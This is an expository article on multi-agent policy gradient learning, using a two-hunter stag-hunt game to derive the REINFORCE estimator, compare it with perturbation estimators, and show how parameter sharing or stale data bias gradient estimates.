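# Multi-agent policy gradient learning from observed actions and rewards

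## The learning problem and what each agent can see

Multi-agent policy gradient learning is a branch of reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. Several programs act in one environment, and each repeatedly adjusts its behaviour in the direction it estimates will increase its own reward. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) lists poker, Stratego, robotics, finance and transport among the uses of multi-agent reinforcement learning. In all of them, each program's reward depends on what the others do, and the others are usually learning too.

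### States, actions, rewards and policies

An agent is anything that makes decisions in the environment. The standard model, described in detail in the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), runs in time steps. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the positions of all the robots in a warehouse, and all agents choose their actions at the same time. Each agent then receives a reward, which is a single number, and the environment moves to a new state. The outcome can be random, but its probabilities depend only on the current state and all the agents' actions. This model is called a Markov game, or stochastic game, and was introduced by Lloyd Shapley in 1953. With only one agent it becomes the Markov decision process of ordinary reinforcement learning, and with one state and one step it becomes the payoff table of elementary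 game theory.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy's parameters are adjustable numbers that determine these probabilities. Agent i's parameters, written θᵢ, might be a single number or the millions of weights in a neural network. The agents' policies together form the joint policy.

One complete run of the game is an episode, and the record of its states, actions and rewards is a trajectory. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over the episode. Often this sum is discounted, which means that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, for some γ between 0 and 1. Albrecht and colleagues point out that γ can be read as the chance of surviving each step. For example, a γ of 0.95 would describe a robot whose battery has a 5% chance of failing after each step.

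Returns vary from episode to episode, so each agent i tries to raise its expected return, Jᵢ. This is its average return over the randomness in the starting state, the environment's transitions and every agent's choice of actions. Jᵢ depends on all the agents' parameters, θ₁ to θₙ, but agent i controls only θᵢ.

### Two hunters

A small game illustrates most of what follows. Two hunters each choose Stag or Hare once, without seeing the other's choice. Catching a stag takes both hunters, but either can catch a hare alone.

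| | Hunter 2: Stag | Hunter 2: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1: Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunter 1: Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Hunter 1's payoff comes first in each cell. The story is Rousseau's, and the payoffs are those the philosopher Skyrms (2001) used in *The Stag Hunt* to separate the pull of mutual benefit from that of personal risk. The game has one state and one step, so a trajectory consists of the two choices and the two payoffs, and each hunter's return is that hunter's payoff.

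Each hunter has one parameter. A logistic function turns it into the probability of choosing Stag:

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−θᵢ))

A large positive θᵢ makes Stag nearly certain and a large negative one makes Hare nearly certain. Both hunters start at θᵢ = 0, where the probability is 1/2. Hunter 1's expected return is

J₁ = 4p₁p₂ + 3(1 − p₁)

which comes to 2.5 at the start.

### Which gradient an agent needs

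Gradient ascent is the plainest way of raising a function: find the slope, take a small step uphill, and repeat. For agent i the update is

θᵢ ← θᵢ + η · ∂Jᵢ/∂θᵢ

where η is a small positive number, the step size. The slope here is the derivative of agent i's expected return with respect to agent i's own parameters, at the joint policy now in use, with every other agent's parameters held fixed. Call it the own gradient. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, build their general account of gradient learning on the same derivative, except that their agents lower costs instead of raising returns.

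Hunter 1's own gradient is the product of two rates. J₁ changes with p₁ at the rate 4p₂ − 3, which is −1 when p₂ is 1/2. The probability p₁ changes with θ₁ at the rate p₁(1 − p₁), which is 1/4 when p₁ is also 1/2. The gradient is therefore −1/4, so hunter 1 should hunt stag a little less often. Skyrms likewise observes that a player who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare will hunt hare. Against such a partner, the average reward is 2 for Stag and 3 for Hare.

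Hunter 1 would do better if hunter 2 hunted stag more often. J₁ rises at the rate 1/2 as θ₂ grows, which is twice as steep as hunter 1's own slope of −1/4. Hunter 1's own gradient leaves out this derivative because hunter 1 does not control θ₂. It also leaves out how hunter 2 will react, in later rounds, to a change in hunter 1's policy.

If the other agents' policies are held fixed, each agent faces an ordinary single-agent decision process. Yorulmaz and colleagues construct this process by averaging the rewards and transition probabilities over the other agents' actions. When p₂ = 1/2, for example, hunter 1 receives 4 or 0 with equal chance whenever it chooses Stag, just as it would from a slot machine with those payouts.

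The other agents' policies also change as they learn. Suppose both hunters take one step with η = 0.4. Each parameter falls to −0.1 and each probability of Stag to about 0.475. Hunter 1's gradient is now about −0.274, whereas it would have been about −0.249 if hunter 2's policy had not changed. The earlier value of −1/4 was correct only for the joint policy at which it was computed. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, call this effect of other agents' learning non-stationarity and take it to be what distinguishes multi-agent from single-agent learning.

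### Nash equilibrium

With several agents there is usually no single best joint policy, because a joint policy that suits one agent may not suit another. The usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent can raise its expected return by changing its own policy alone. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) states the same condition in single-agent terms, requiring each agent's policy to be optimal in the decision process that the other agents' policies create for it.

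Both hunters choosing Stag is an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches gets 3 instead of 4. Both choosing Hare is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches gets 0 instead of 3. Each hunter gets less there than if both chose Stag, so an equilibrium need not be a good outcome. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each hunter chooses Stag with probability 3/4. Stag and Hare then give the same average reward of 3, so neither hunter can gain by changing its policy. With logistic policies, the hunters can approach either pure equilibrium but never reach it, because a probability of exactly 0 or 1 would require an infinite parameter.

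A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so Mazumdar and colleagues work with local Nash equilibria, where no agent gains from a small change to its own parameters. In their setting, each agent's gradient with respect to its own parameters is zero at such a point. But these gradients can also all be zero at a joint policy where some agent could still gain from a small change to its own parameters.

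### Estimates, bias and variance

The −1/4 came from a formula that contains the payoffs and p₂. An agent that knows neither must estimate its gradient from samples of play, and the estimate can suffer from bias and variance. Bias is the difference between the true value and the average of the estimate over many repetitions, and it is zero for an unbiased estimate. Variance measures how widely individual estimates scatter around that average.

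An easier task is to estimate J₁ at the starting policies. Hunter 1 plays one round and records its payoff, which is 4 with probability 1/4, 0 with probability 1/4, or 3 with probability 1/2. The average is 2.5, so one payoff is an unbiased estimate of J₁. It is a poor estimate, though, because no single payoff equals 2.5 and the variance is 2.25, which means a typical error of 1.5. Averaging 100 independent rounds reduces the typical error to 0.15. If the estimate were biased, averaging more rounds would only bring it closer to the wrong value.

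Mazumdar and colleagues model gradient learning from samples in a similar way. Each agent steps along its own true gradient plus noise with zero mean and finite variance.

### What an agent can observe

How an agent might form such an estimate depends on what it sees. Suppose hunter 1 chose Stag and hunter 2 chose Hare. Hunter 1's record of the round could contain any of the following.

| What the agent observes | Hunter 1's record |
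|---|---|
| State, own action, own reward | Stag, 0 |
| The same, plus others' actions | Stag, 0; hunter 2 chose Hare |
| The same, plus others' rewards | Stag, 0; hunter 2 chose Hare and got 3 |
| The same, plus others' policies or parameters | All of that, and θ₂ = 0 |

**Each agent sees only its own record.** *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) defines this setting precisely. After an episode, each player has a list of states, its own actions and its own rewards, but does not see the other player's actions. The paper also limits each player's memory to a constant number of past trajectories and parameter vectors, so that players cannot reconstruct the whole game and solve it on their own. An agent that updates from such a record and treats all other agents as part of the environment is called an independent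 learner.

Yorulmaz and colleagues call learning under these restrictions "radically uncoupled" and distinguish two kinds of feedback. With partial feedback, a player sees only its own trajectory. With full feedback, it learns the exact expected value of each of its own actions in every state, so hunter 1 would know that Stag is worth 2 and Hare 3 without having to sample either. Partial feedback is the more realistic starting point because full feedback gives the player so much information.

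Even this lowest level assumes that the agent sees the state, but many agents see only part of it. For example, a robot may see only what is near it, and a player in a strategy game may see only the part of the map it has explored.

**Others' actions.** In the textbook version of a Markov game, every agent sees everyone's past actions. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues report that most of the algorithms in their survey assume this, but the assumption often fails in practice. Albrecht and colleagues give two examples. In robot soccer, a robot sees the whole field but has to infer an opponent's pass from the movement of the ball. In a market, everyone sees the prices, but each trader's orders stay private.

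An agent's own rewards can reveal some of this information. If hunter 1 knows the payoff table, it can infer from a reward of 0 for Stag that hunter 2 chose Hare, but it learns nothing about hunter 2's choice from a reward of 3 for Hare. Agents in this field often do not know the table, even the half that lists their own payoffs.

In some games, an agent can work out the other agents' rewards from its own. When all agents share one reward, each already knows what the others received, and in a two-player zero-sum game, each player's reward is the negative of the other's. *Multi-agent Actor-Critic with Time Dynamical Opponent Model* (2022) relies on this to justify letting every agent use the others' rewards. The argument does not cover games with no fixed relation between the rewards. In those games, someone has to report the rewards, and a self-interested agent may have reason to misreport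 its own.

**Others' policies or parameters.** Seeing an agent's actions gives much less information than knowing the probabilities behind them. If hunter 2 kept its policy fixed for 100 rounds, hunter 1 could count the Stags and estimate p₂ to within about 0.05. But hunter 2 is learning, so its policy shifts while hunter 1 counts. Hunter 1 could even have complete prior knowledge of the reward function (here, the payoff table), which is the highest level in the ranking by Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, and still know nothing about θ₂.

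Access to parameters is realistic when one developer trains all the agents together, usually in simulation. It is much less realistic when the agents have different owners. A trading firm, for example, has no reason to show its policy to rivals, who could exploit it. Even owners on good terms face practical limits. Yorulmaz and colleagues write that bandwidth, latency and privacy can make pooling information across a large system difficult or infeasible. Some learning methods need other agents' parameters, or a good estimate of them, notably methods that predict another agent's next update.

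### Two questions

At the bottom of this ladder, hunter 1 has a record of its own choices and payoffs, but it does not know the payoff table and has never seen θ₂. It can still estimate the −1/4 without bias. Mazumdar and colleagues show that an agent in this position can do so without using the other agents' policies or the rules by which the environment changes.

If hunter 2 does the same, each hunter follows an estimate that was right only for the joint policy that produced it. To study where such learners end up, Mazumdar and colleagues ask whether every joint policy that attracts the learners is an equilibrium of the game, and whether every equilibrium attracts them.

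## Building the gradient estimate from one agent's record

Hunter 1 can estimate its gradient of −1/4 without bias using only its own policy and its record of its own actions and rewards. The derivation starts from the probability of a whole trajectory, which depends on much that the agent does not know, but every unknown term drops out.

### From trajectory probabilities to scores

Let τ stand for one trajectory. In a Markov game its probability is the product

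P(τ) = μ(s₀) · ∏ₜ [ π₁(a₁ₜ | sₜ) · … · πₙ(aₙₜ | sₜ) · q(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ]

where ∏ₜ means "multiply over all the steps t". The factor μ(s₀) is the probability of the starting state. The factor πⱼ(aⱼₜ | sₜ) is the probability, under agent j's policy, of the action that agent j took at step t. The factor q is the probability that the environment then moves to state sₜ₊₁, given the actions aₜ of all the agents. The agents' probabilities multiply because each agent makes its own random choice after seeing the state. In the hunters' game there is one state and one step, so μ and q equal 1, and the probability that hunter 1 chooses Stag while hunter 2 chooses Hare is simply p₁(1 − p₂).

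Agent i's expected return is the average of its return Rᵢ(τ) over all possible trajectories:

Jᵢ = Σ_τ P(τ) · Rᵢ(τ)

A change in θᵢ does not alter the return that belongs to a given trajectory. It alters only how likely the trajectory is, so

∂Jᵢ/∂θᵢ = Σ_τ Rᵢ(τ) · ∂P(τ)/∂θᵢ

An agent cannot estimate this sum directly by playing, because the weights ∂P(τ)/∂θᵢ are not probabilities. Some are negative, and together they add up to zero. The remedy is to multiply and divide each term by P(τ). The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, which gives

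∂Jᵢ/∂θᵢ = Σ_τ P(τ) · Rᵢ(τ) · ∂ log P(τ)/∂θᵢ

The weights are now probabilities again, so the gradient is the average of Rᵢ(τ) · ∂ log P(τ)/∂θᵢ over trajectories, and each episode draws trajectory τ with probability P(τ). Baxter and Bartlett (2001), in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, give this argument for any random outcome whose probabilities depend on parameters. They note that moving the derivative inside the sum requires mild regularity conditions. The hunters' game meets these conditions because it has four possible trajectories and every action's probability stays positive and varies smoothly.

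The agent still does not know P(τ). But the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log P(τ) = log μ(s₀) + Σₜ log q(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) + Σₜ Σⱼ log πⱼ(aⱼₜ | sₜ)

Take the derivative of each part with respect to θᵢ. The starting state does not depend on agent i's parameters, so the first part contributes nothing. The transition probabilities depend on the actions, but a given trajectory already specifies the actions, so they too are fixed numbers with derivative zero. Another agent's policy depends on θⱼ and not on θᵢ, so its terms vanish as well. Only agent i's own action probabilities remain:

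∂ log P(τ)/∂θᵢ = Σₜ zᵢₜ, where zᵢₜ = ∂ log πᵢ(aᵢₜ | sₜ)/∂θᵢ

The quantity zᵢₜ is the score of the action that agent i took at step t. It is positive for a parameter if raising that parameter would make the action more likely. Substituting it into the average gives an estimate that agent i can compute from a single episode:

ĝᵢ = Rᵢ(τ) · Σₜ zᵢₜ

This is the basic score-function estimator, usually called REINFORCE. The name comes from Williams (1992), *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. Daskalakis and colleagues write the estimate in the same form for each player in a two-player game.

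The gradient depends on the other agents' policies, but these enter the estimate through the data rather than as explicit terms. Together with the environment, they determine how often each trajectory occurs and the rewards it yields. Agent i samples these trajectories and rewards by playing, so it doesn't need a model of the other agents or the environment.

The state appears in the estimate only as the input to agent i's own policy. An agent that sees only part of the state can therefore use a policy that depends on its observations and compute the score from them. *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, 2000) works out this case for agents with different and unreliable views of the same environment.

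### Crediting rewards to earlier actions

The basic form multiplies the score of every action by the whole return, including rewards the agent received before it acted. An action cannot change those earlier rewards, so they add only noise to the estimate, which makes the basic form inefficient in long episodes.

Leaving them out does not change the average of the estimate. In any state, the average score over the agent's own choice of action is zero:

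Σₐ πᵢ(a | s) · ∂ log πᵢ(a | s)/∂θᵢ = Σₐ ∂πᵢ(a | s)/∂θᵢ = 0

The last step holds because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes must cancel. By the time the agent acts at step t, any earlier reward is a fixed number. Multiplying a fixed number by a score with average zero gives zero on average, whatever the number is. The agent can therefore keep only the rewards from step t onwards:

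ĝᵢ = Σₜ zᵢₜ · Gᵢₜ, where Gᵢₜ = Σₖ₌ₜ γᵏ rᵢₖ

Here rᵢₖ is agent i's reward at step k, and the sum runs from step t to the end of the episode. The quantity Gᵢₜ is the reward-to-go. Rewards are discounted from the start of the episode, as in the return. Baxter and Bartlett credit the simplification to Williams, and REINFORCE is still usually written this way.

Suppose the hunters play two rounds with their starting policies and no discounting. The true gradient for hunter 1 is then −0.5, twice the one-round value, and both forms of the estimate average −0.5. The variance is 14.75 for the basic form and 9.375 for the reward-to-go form. The reward-to-go form has lower variance only because it drops one product, the first round's payoff times the second round's score. Longer episodes contain many more such products.

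The agent need not store the whole episode either. The same sum can be arranged by reward, so that each reward multiplies the scores of all the actions up to that point, and an agent can then build it up as play goes on:

1. At the start of an episode, set two running totals to zero: z for the scores and g for the estimate. Each has one entry per parameter.
2. At each step, observe the state, draw an action from πᵢ, and add the score of that action to z.
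3. Receive the reward, multiply it by γᵗ and by z, and add the result to g.
4. When the episode ends, keep g as one estimate of the own gradient.
5. Play N episodes in this way with θᵢ unchanged, and average the N estimates.
6. Update θᵢ ← θᵢ + η · (the average), and start again.

The procedure needs memory equal to a small multiple of the number of parameters, however long the episode lasts, so it fits the memory limit that Daskalakis and colleagues place on independent learners. The average in step 5 estimates the gradient at the joint policy used in those N episodes. If the other agents change their policies partway through, the episodes no longer come from one joint policy, so a check for bias has to cover this case, among others.

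### The estimate in the hunters' game

For a logistic policy, the derivative of log p₁ with respect to θ₁ is 1 − p₁, and the derivative of log(1 − p₁) is −p₁. At the starting policies, where p₁ = 1/2, hunter 1's score is therefore +1/2 when it chooses Stag and −1/2 when it chooses Hare. One round has four possible outcomes.

| Hunter 1 | Hunter 2 | Probability | Hunter 1's payoff | Score | Estimate |
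|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | Stag | 1/4 | 4 | +0.5 | +2 |
| Stag | Hare | 1/4 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Hare | Stag | 1/4 | 3 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Hare | Hare | 1/4 | 3 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The average of the last column is (2 + 0 − 1.5 − 1.5)/4 = −0.25, which is the true own gradient. The two match for any p₁ and p₂. Stag contributes p₁(1 − p₁) · 4p₂ to the average and Hare contributes −p₁(1 − p₁) · 3, so the total is p₁(1 − p₁)(4p₂ − 3), the formula from the payoff table.

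No single outcome produces an estimate equal to the gradient, −0.25. The squared estimates average (4 + 0 + 2.25 + 2.25)/4 = 2.125, and subtracting the square of the mean leaves a variance of 2.0625. A typical error is therefore about 1.44, nearly six times the size of the gradient. One round in four gives an estimate with the wrong sign, and another one in four gives an estimate of zero.

With a step size of 0.4 and one round per update, hunter 1's parameter θ₁ moves from 0 to 0.8 if both hunters chose Stag, which raises the hunter's probability of choosing Stag to 0.69. If hunter 1 chose Hare, θ₁ moves to −0.6 and the probability falls to 0.35. The average change in θ₁ is −0.1, the same as the true gradient would produce, but no single update changes θ₁ by that amount. Averaging 100 rounds reduces the typical error in the gradient estimate to 0.14. Reducing it to a tenth of the gradient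 takes 3,300 rounds.

In the row of the table with a zero estimate, hunter 1 has just failed at a stag hunt but does not adjust its policy. The basic estimator makes an action more likely in proportion to its return, so a return of zero changes nothing, and hunter 1 learns to avoid Stag only through the good payoffs that follow Hare. This matters a good deal in the series of auctions described in *Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026), where an agent whose bids all lose gets a return of exactly zero. The agent started with bids around 10, well above the winning threshold of 5. At one step size, all three runs of REINFORCE improved briefly and then fell to nearly zero reward, because an update had moved most bids below the threshold and most episodes after that contributed nothing to the gradient estimate.

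The estimate is still unbiased in that region, but learning may not recover within the time available. When winning bids are rare, the true gradient is close to zero, and a batch of 50 episodes may contain no win.

### Why the agent need not see the others' actions

Mazumdar and colleagues give two accounts of the data an agent needs. In section 4.2.1 of their paper, they write that an agent can form an unbiased gradient estimate without access to the others' policies "as long as they observe" all the other agents' actions. They then list every agent's rewards, actions and states as sufficient data. In Appendix C.3, they build the estimate from the states and the agent's own actions and rewards, and they state that nothing more is necessary.

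The appendix correctly states what an unbiased estimate requires. The data in section 4.2.1 are sufficient, but they include more than an agent needs. The other agents' actions affect agent i's estimate only through the rewards it receives and the states it passes through, and its own record already contains both. For example, hunter 1 cannot tell from its payoff of 3 which of the two Hare rows in the hunters' table occurred, but its estimate is −1.5 in both cases.

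The stricter condition may come from the way game theorists write rewards. Agent i's reward is a function of the state and everyone's actions, so computing it requires knowing all of them. An agent that knew its reward function but never received a reward would therefore have to observe what the others did. If the agent receives the reward, it already has the function's value and doesn't need to compute it.

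The same conclusion follows from the single-agent process that Yorulmaz and colleagues construct. REINFORCE works in any single-agent process, including one whose randomness comes partly from other agents, and it uses only the states and the agent's own actions and rewards. The agent doesn't need to observe other agents' actions, though doing so can make the estimate less noisy.

### Origins, and the case of a shared reward

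Baxter and Bartlett trace the score-function method to work on simulation by Aleksandrov, Sysoyev and Shemeneva in 1968 and by Rubinstein in 1969. The method obtains the whole gradient from a single run of the system. The alternative was to adjust each parameter in turn and run the system again, which is impractical when there are many parameters. Several researchers extended the method in the 1980s to processes that unfold over time, and Williams independently developed a version for learning in episodes.

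Williams's paper is about neural networks, but it already describes something close to a team of agents. Each unit in the network produces random outputs and is "itself a learning agent". The environment broadcasts one reward to all the units, and each unit adjusts its own weights by a step size times the reward times the score of its own output. Williams also allows each unit to subtract a baseline from the reward to reduce noise. The main theorem shows that the average update of the whole network never points in a direction that decreases expected reward. When all the weights use the same step size, the average update is exactly that step size times the gradient of expected reward. One of Williams's examples, the Bernoulli-logistic unit, chooses between two outputs with a logistic probability. Hunter 1 is such a unit with a single constant input.

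Peshkin and colleagues made the multi-agent reading explicit. They consider agents that all receive the same reward, and they compare two ways of training them. In one, a central learner adjusts all the parameters at once, using the joint policy that results from multiplying the agents' action probabilities. In the other, each agent runs REINFORCE on its own record. The central learner needs the derivative of

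log [ π₁ · π₂ · … · πₙ ] = log π₁ + log π₂ + … + log πₙ

and the derivative with respect to agent k's parameters removes every term except log πₖ. So the part of the central estimate that concerns agent k is the estimate agent k would have made alone. If the agents place their separate estimates end to end, they get the central estimate exactly, and not just on average. Starting from the same parameters and the same data, the two methods make identical updates at every step, even though the separate agents never learn what the others chose. The agents do have to update at the same time, and Peshkin and colleagues suggest that the arrival of the rewards could provide the signal.

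Baxter and Bartlett report the same identity for their algorithm, GPOMDP, which is designed for tasks that never end. GPOMDP discounts older scores so that their sum does not keep growing. This discounting makes its estimate slightly biased, but the identity still holds because it concerns how the estimate is divided among the agents.

Sharing the reward reverses the direction of hunter 1's average update. Suppose the hunters pool their payoffs and each receives the total, which is 8 if both choose Stag, 3 if they choose differently and 6 if both choose Hare. Hunter 1's four estimates are now +4, +1.5, −1.5 and −3. Their average is +0.25, so hunter 1 should hunt stag more often, whereas the same estimator at the same policies averaged −0.25 with separate payoffs. The pooled reward includes the benefit to hunter 2 of having a partner, which the gradient of hunter 1's own payoff leaves out.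 Pooling also means that the two hunters together follow the gradient of one function, their total expected payoff. With separate payoffs, each estimate is still correct for the hunter that makes it, but the pair is not, in general, the gradient of any single function.

The identity also does not cover joint policies that separate agents cannot carry out. Peshkin and colleagues use the example of a meal in which one agent chooses the drink and another the food. The best plan is vodka with pickles 10% of the time and milk with cereal 90%. Two agents that randomize separately at those rates would serve a mismatched meal 18% of the time. A central learner could avoid this by choosing drink and food together, but the central learner in the theorem is already limited to separate choices.

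The formula has changed little since then. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses it for agents that work together on a task, where an action may be a single token or a whole turn. Each agent multiplies the scores of its actions by a measure of its contribution to the shared reward, with the other agents' parameters held fixed.

### Perturbing parameters or actions instead

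An agent can also estimate its gradient without computing any scores, by changing its parameters a little in a random direction, playing, and observing the payoff. *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting* (Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan, 2005) gives the example of a company that decides each week how much to spend on several advertising channels. The company learns its total profit but not what it would have earned from a different budget.

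Their estimate needs one payoff. Let x be the current vector of d numbers, which may be policy parameters or a continuous action such as a budget. Draw a random direction u of length 1, play x + δu for some small distance δ, observe the payoff f(x + δu), and compute

ĝ = (d/δ) · f(x + δu) · u

With a single number, d = 1 and u is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The estimate is then f(x + δ)/δ half the time and −f(x − δ)/δ the other half, with average

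[ f(x + δ) − f(x − δ) ] / (2δ)

This is the slope of the straight line between two points on either side of x. It is also the exact derivative of a smoothed version of f, whose value at x is the average of f over the interval from x − δ to x + δ. Flaxman and colleagues prove the corresponding result in any number of dimensions, using a ball of radius δ instead of the interval and without requiring f to be differentiable. So the estimate is unbiased for the gradient of the smoothed function but generally biased for the gradient of f.

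Papers sometimes describe this estimate imprecisely. *Distributed Online Convex Optimization with Efficient Communication* (2026) uses the one-point estimate and calls it unbiased for the gradient of the original function. That is true for linear and quadratic functions, whose gradients smoothing leaves unchanged, but not in general. Mazumdar and colleagues correctly refer to the smoothed function but leave out the factor d/δ. This changes the average estimate's length but not its direction, so a suitable step size can make up for it.

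To see how the choice of δ affects the gradient estimate, suppose hunter 2 keeps choosing Stag with probability 1/2. Before each round, hunter 1 adds +δ or −δ to θ₁, then plays from the altered policy and multiplies its payoff by +1/δ or −1/δ, respectively. The true gradient is still −0.25.

| Method | Average estimate | Bias | Variance of one estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation, δ = 2 | −0.190 | 0.060 | 2.09 |
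| Perturbation, δ = 1 | −0.231 | 0.019 | 8.45 |
| Perturbation, δ = 0.5 | −0.245 | 0.005 | 33.9 |
| Perturbation, δ = 0.1 | −0.2498 | 0.0002 | 850 |
| Score function | −0.25 | 0 | 2.06 |

A large δ measures the slope over too wide an interval, which biases the estimate. A smaller δ reduces this bias, but the variance grows roughly as 1/δ² because every payoff is divided by δ. The best δ depends on how much data the agent has. With 100 rounds, the typical total error is about 0.16 for δ = 2 and 0.29 for δ = 1. With 10,000 rounds, δ = 1 is more accurate, with an error of about 0.03 compared with 0.06 for δ = 2, because averaging has removed most of the noise and left the bias. The score-function estimate is better than all four at any number of rounds.

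The number of parameters, d, also matters. If payoffs lie between −C and C, a single perturbation estimate can be as long as dC/δ, which is very large for a neural network with a million weights. Perturbing the action instead of the weights helps because d is then only the number of quantities the agent chooses.

For continuous actions, the two approaches are nearly the same. Suppose an agent plays an adjustable mean action x plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The score with respect to x is the noise divided by σ², so REINFORCE multiplies the payoff by a scaled random perturbation, much as Flaxman and colleagues do. This gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the noisy policy's expected return, which is a smoothed function of x. The estimate is biased only if it is used as the gradient for the action x played without noise.

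With several learners, the one-point estimate has a practical advantage over more accurate perturbation methods. The usual way to reduce noise is to take the difference between payoffs at two nearby points. Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos (2018), in *Bandit learning in concave N-person games*, point out that this fails when the other players are also experimenting. In one of their examples, several firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. A firm that produces slightly more this week and slightly less next week cannot attribute the change in profit to its own output, because its competitors have changed theirs too. The one-point estimate avoids this problem because it uses only one week's profit. The other firms' experiments still bias the estimate by smoothing the firm's payoff function, and keeping trial outputs within the firm's capacity adds a further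 small bias.

During learning, δ has to approach zero or the bias will remain, but if it shrinks too quickly, the noise in the gradient estimate grows too fast for the falling step size to offset. For strongly monotone games, in which the players' gradients always point the joint action towards a single equilibrium, Bravo and colleagues let the step size fall as 1/n and δ as 1/n^(1/3), where n is the number of rounds. The expected squared distance from equilibrium then falls at least as fast as 1/n^(1/3), up to a constant. With unbiased gradient estimates of bounded variance, they obtain a rate of 1/n in the same games. Under these guarantees, reducing the squared distance tenfold takes about ten times as many rounds with unbiased estimates and about a thousand times as many with one-point perturbations.

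## Checking that the estimate is unbiased

The derivation of the score-function estimator removed every term that agent i could not compute, because those terms do not depend on θᵢ. It also assumed that the trajectories come from the joint policy whose gradient the agent wants, and that the agent multiplies its actual return by its actual score. Training programs often break one of these assumptions. When this happens, the program still runs and the estimates look as noisy as usual, but they average to the wrong value.

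### The agent's parameters act only through its own action probabilities

The probability of a trajectory includes the other agents' action probabilities, whose derivatives with respect to θᵢ are zero only if those probabilities don't depend on θᵢ. Parameter sharing, in which several agents run copies of one network, breaks this condition. Developers often use it for teams of similar agents because it lets them train one set of weights on every agent's experience.

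Suppose both hunters use the same parameter θ, so that p₁ = p₂ = p. Hunter 1's expected return becomes

J₁ = 4p² + 3(1 − p)

which changes with p at the rate 8p − 3. At p = 1/2 this rate is 1, and p changes with θ at the rate 1/4, so the true derivative is +0.25. Hunter 1's record and its own scores are the same as before, so its estimate still averages −0.25. A step in that direction lowers p for both hunters and leaves both worse off.

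The remedy is to add up the scores of all the actions that θ influenced. The total score is +1 when both hunters choose Stag, −1 when both choose Hare and 0 otherwise. Multiplying it by hunter 1's payoff gives estimates of 4, −3, 0 and 0, which average +0.25. Hunter 1 cannot compute these estimates from its own record, because after a payoff of 3 for Hare the total score could be 0 or −1. So agents that share parameters do need information about each other's actions.

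The −0.25 is the slope for a hunter that could change its own copy of θ while its partner's copy stayed the same, which is what matters for a Nash equilibrium. It is wrong only when used as the derivative with respect to the number the program adjusts.

An opponent that reads the agent's parameters causes the same error. If hunter 2 reads θ₁ before each round and hunts stag with probability p₁, the arithmetic is identical. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) discusses environments whose rewards or transitions depend directly on the agent's policy in this way. It cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that agents which learn a value for each action may fail to reach the best policy in such environments. Hunter 1 could not detect the problem from a record at a single value of θ₁, because at p₁ = 1/2, for example, the four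 outcomes are equally likely whether hunter 2 is matching p₁ or tossing a coin.

The reward can also depend on θᵢ directly. Suppose a developer subtracts a penalty of θ₁²/10 from hunter 1's reward each round to keep the parameter small. The penalty doesn't depend on hunter 1's action, so its product with the score averages zero and the estimate omits the penalty's effect on the gradient. Baxter and Bartlett give the missing term, which is the derivative of the reward with respect to θᵢ. In this example it is −θ₁/5, which hunter 1 can add to the estimate.

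The proof also holds when the other agents react to what agent i does. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, needed a method for cars merging among drivers who react to them and whose behaviour may depend on more than the current state. They therefore let the probability of each new state depend on the whole history of states and actions. Given that history, the probability still does not depend on θᵢ, so the same proof applies.

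For example, let the hunters play two rounds. Hunter 2 tosses a coin in round one, and in round two it repeats whatever hunter 1 did in round one. Hunter 1's expected return is

J₁ = [2p₁ + 3(1 − p₁)] + [4p₁² + 3(1 − p₁)]

and its gradient at p₁ = 1/2 is exactly zero, compared with −0.5 when hunter 2 tosses a coin both times. The reward-to-go estimate gets this right. Each round's score times the same round's payoff averages −0.25. The first score times the second payoff averages +0.5, because the second payoff averages 3.5 after Stag and 1.5 after Hare. The sum is zero, and hunter 1 never had to know that it was being copied. The own gradient still leaves out any change that hunter 2 makes to its parameters after the episode.

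### The data come from the current joint policy

Suppose hunter 1 has collected a large record under the starting policies, and hunter 2 then raises its probability of choosing Stag from 0.5 to 0.9. Hunter 1's true gradient is now (1/4)(4 × 0.9 − 3) = +0.15. The old record still gives −0.25, so hunter 1 would move away from Stag even though Stag is now the better choice. If hunter 2 makes the change halfway through a batch, the average is −0.05, which is not the gradient at either joint policy.

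Importance weighting is a standard correction for old data in single-agent reinforcement learning. The agent multiplies each old sample by the probability of its action under the new policy, divided by the probability under the old one. Here hunter 1 has not changed its policy, so every weight is 1 and the estimate stays at −0.25. If hunter 1 has changed too, its weights correct only for its own change. In the earlier example where both hunters take one step of size 0.4, old data with hunter 1's weights give −0.249, which would be the gradient if hunter 2 had not changed. The true gradient is −0.274.

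Correcting the average requires hunter 2's weights, which are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for rounds in which hunter 2 chose Stag and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the rest. They bring the average to +0.15. To use them, hunter 1 must know what hunter 2 did in each round, how likely that action was then, and how likely it is now, which is far more than an independent learner sees.

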